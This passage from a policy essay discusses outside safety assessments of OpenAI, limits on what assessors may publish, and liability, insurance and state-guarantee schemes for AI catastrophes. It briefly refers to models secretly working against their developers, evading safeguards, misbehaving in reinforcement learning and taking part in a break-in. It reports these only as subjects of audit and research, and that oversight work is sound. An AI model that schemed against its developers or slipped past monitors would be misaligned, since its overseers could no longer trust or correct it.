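| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
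| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

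This is much less than employees can see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

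OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it cannot ask Apollo to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These disclosures at least help readers judge how much to rely on a report that finds no problems.

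Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies commonly ask for this when someone finds a security flaw, and it is reasonable if the delay has a limit. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is much harder to defend, since one such model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing, but no public authority is listed as a recipient. OpenAI could send the full findings to the AI Office too without revealing anything to competitors.

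Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, has a more basic objection to this auditing. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but AI developers do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She thinks outsiders need to see the evidence before a science of measurement, and standards based on it, can develop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer, in which developers make specific claims and assessors try to disprove them. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

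That is an improvement, because an outsider can see what would count as failure. But Cotra's concern applies to METR's report on Anthropic, whose redacted evidence other researchers cannot check or build on. Drug law has a useful compromise, in which the FDA can repeat a company's analysis on data that competitors never see. An official body with the full report could do the same for AI.

### Sharing the bill among developers

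The usual precedent for covering damages is the Price-Anderson Act's shared pool for nuclear accidents. Cristian Trout argued in 2024 that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have strict but limited liability for catastrophes and be required to carry insurance. Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that other developers pay any damages the responsible developer cannot.

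Making AI developers share the bill for an accident would give them a reason to watch each other, but there are few of them to share it. The nuclear scheme raises about $15 billion from 95 reactors. Six AI developers would have to pay $2.5 billion each to match that, and $167 billion each to cover $1 trillion. If their models had a common flaw, several developers might be in trouble at once. They also compete fiercely, so they are less likely than nuclear utilities to let each other inspect their work, and one company's accident might bring the others new customers. However, Trout notes that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives developers a reason to prevent each other's accidents.

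A large developer is judgment-proof only for disasters whose damage exceeds what the firm is worth. Gyges describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business, twenty times the size of the firm in the earlier example. A firm worth $1 trillion would spend $200 million a year to halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything, because that saves it an expected $500 million. Its incentive to prevent a $1 trillion disaster would therefore be about right. For a $10 trillion disaster, such as a severe pandemic, it would still spend at most $500 million on a precaution worth $5 billion to society.

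Victims are worse off than these figures suggest. Much of a developer's value reflects expected future profit, which would vanish after a catastrophe. The prospect of losing $1 trillion deters the owners, but courts could distribute only cash, chips and buildings. TEPCO's shareholders also lost most of their money, but their losses did not pay for the Fukushima disaster. Smaller developers, and companies that modify someone else's model, remain judgment-proof in the ordinary sense of having too few assets to pay damages.

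Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accordingly emphasises reasons other than judgment-proofness why AI developers take too little care: the race for market share, the cost of safety research that competitors can copy, and overconfidence in a young industry. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, treats judgment-proofness as a central problem. In a 2024 article he proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where something much worse could have happened. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a minor accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million a year. Adding $1 billion in damages after each minor accident would charge the developer the same expected amount while it could still pay. However, the courts would have to estimate the 1 in 100,000 chance,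 and the American Council could not produce a comparable figure for MetLife.

### Compulsory insurance and the state as insurer

Insurance might correct some of these incentives. In Trout's model, it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh firms' loss of caution once they are covered. The insurer can charge careful firms less, leave each firm to bear part of its losses, monitor its behaviour or refuse cover. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic harm to outsiders, since customers already punish a company for defects in the product they use.

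Trout therefore wants a narrow insurance requirement rather than a broad one, covering only the few largest developers and only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, because competing insurers might underprice the risk to win business. Ideally, it would be a mutual owned by the developers, like the one that insures American reactor sites. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because then no outsider would have a reason to check its conduct. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

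Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, who defends designating non-banks, are more pessimistic. Their *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws on cybersecurity, where insurance has improved companies' defences less than its supporters hoped. Trout acknowledges that insurers may also encourage box-ticking. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging, but the insurer there could use INPO's ratings. An AI insurer would need something similar from METR or another assessor, and it could hardly price a risk from redacted reports.

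Private insurance will not fully cover the worst case, and the state will probably face pressure to pay the rest. If developers expect this, they have less reason to be careful, particularly if so many businesses depend on their models that the government could not let the developers fail. The government could instead charge developers in advance for a guarantee. Covering losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion would be worth $900 million a year if the annual chance of the full loss were 1 in 1,000, and $90 million if it were 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The fee would also have to be higher for riskier developers, unlike the flat American tax on vaccines.
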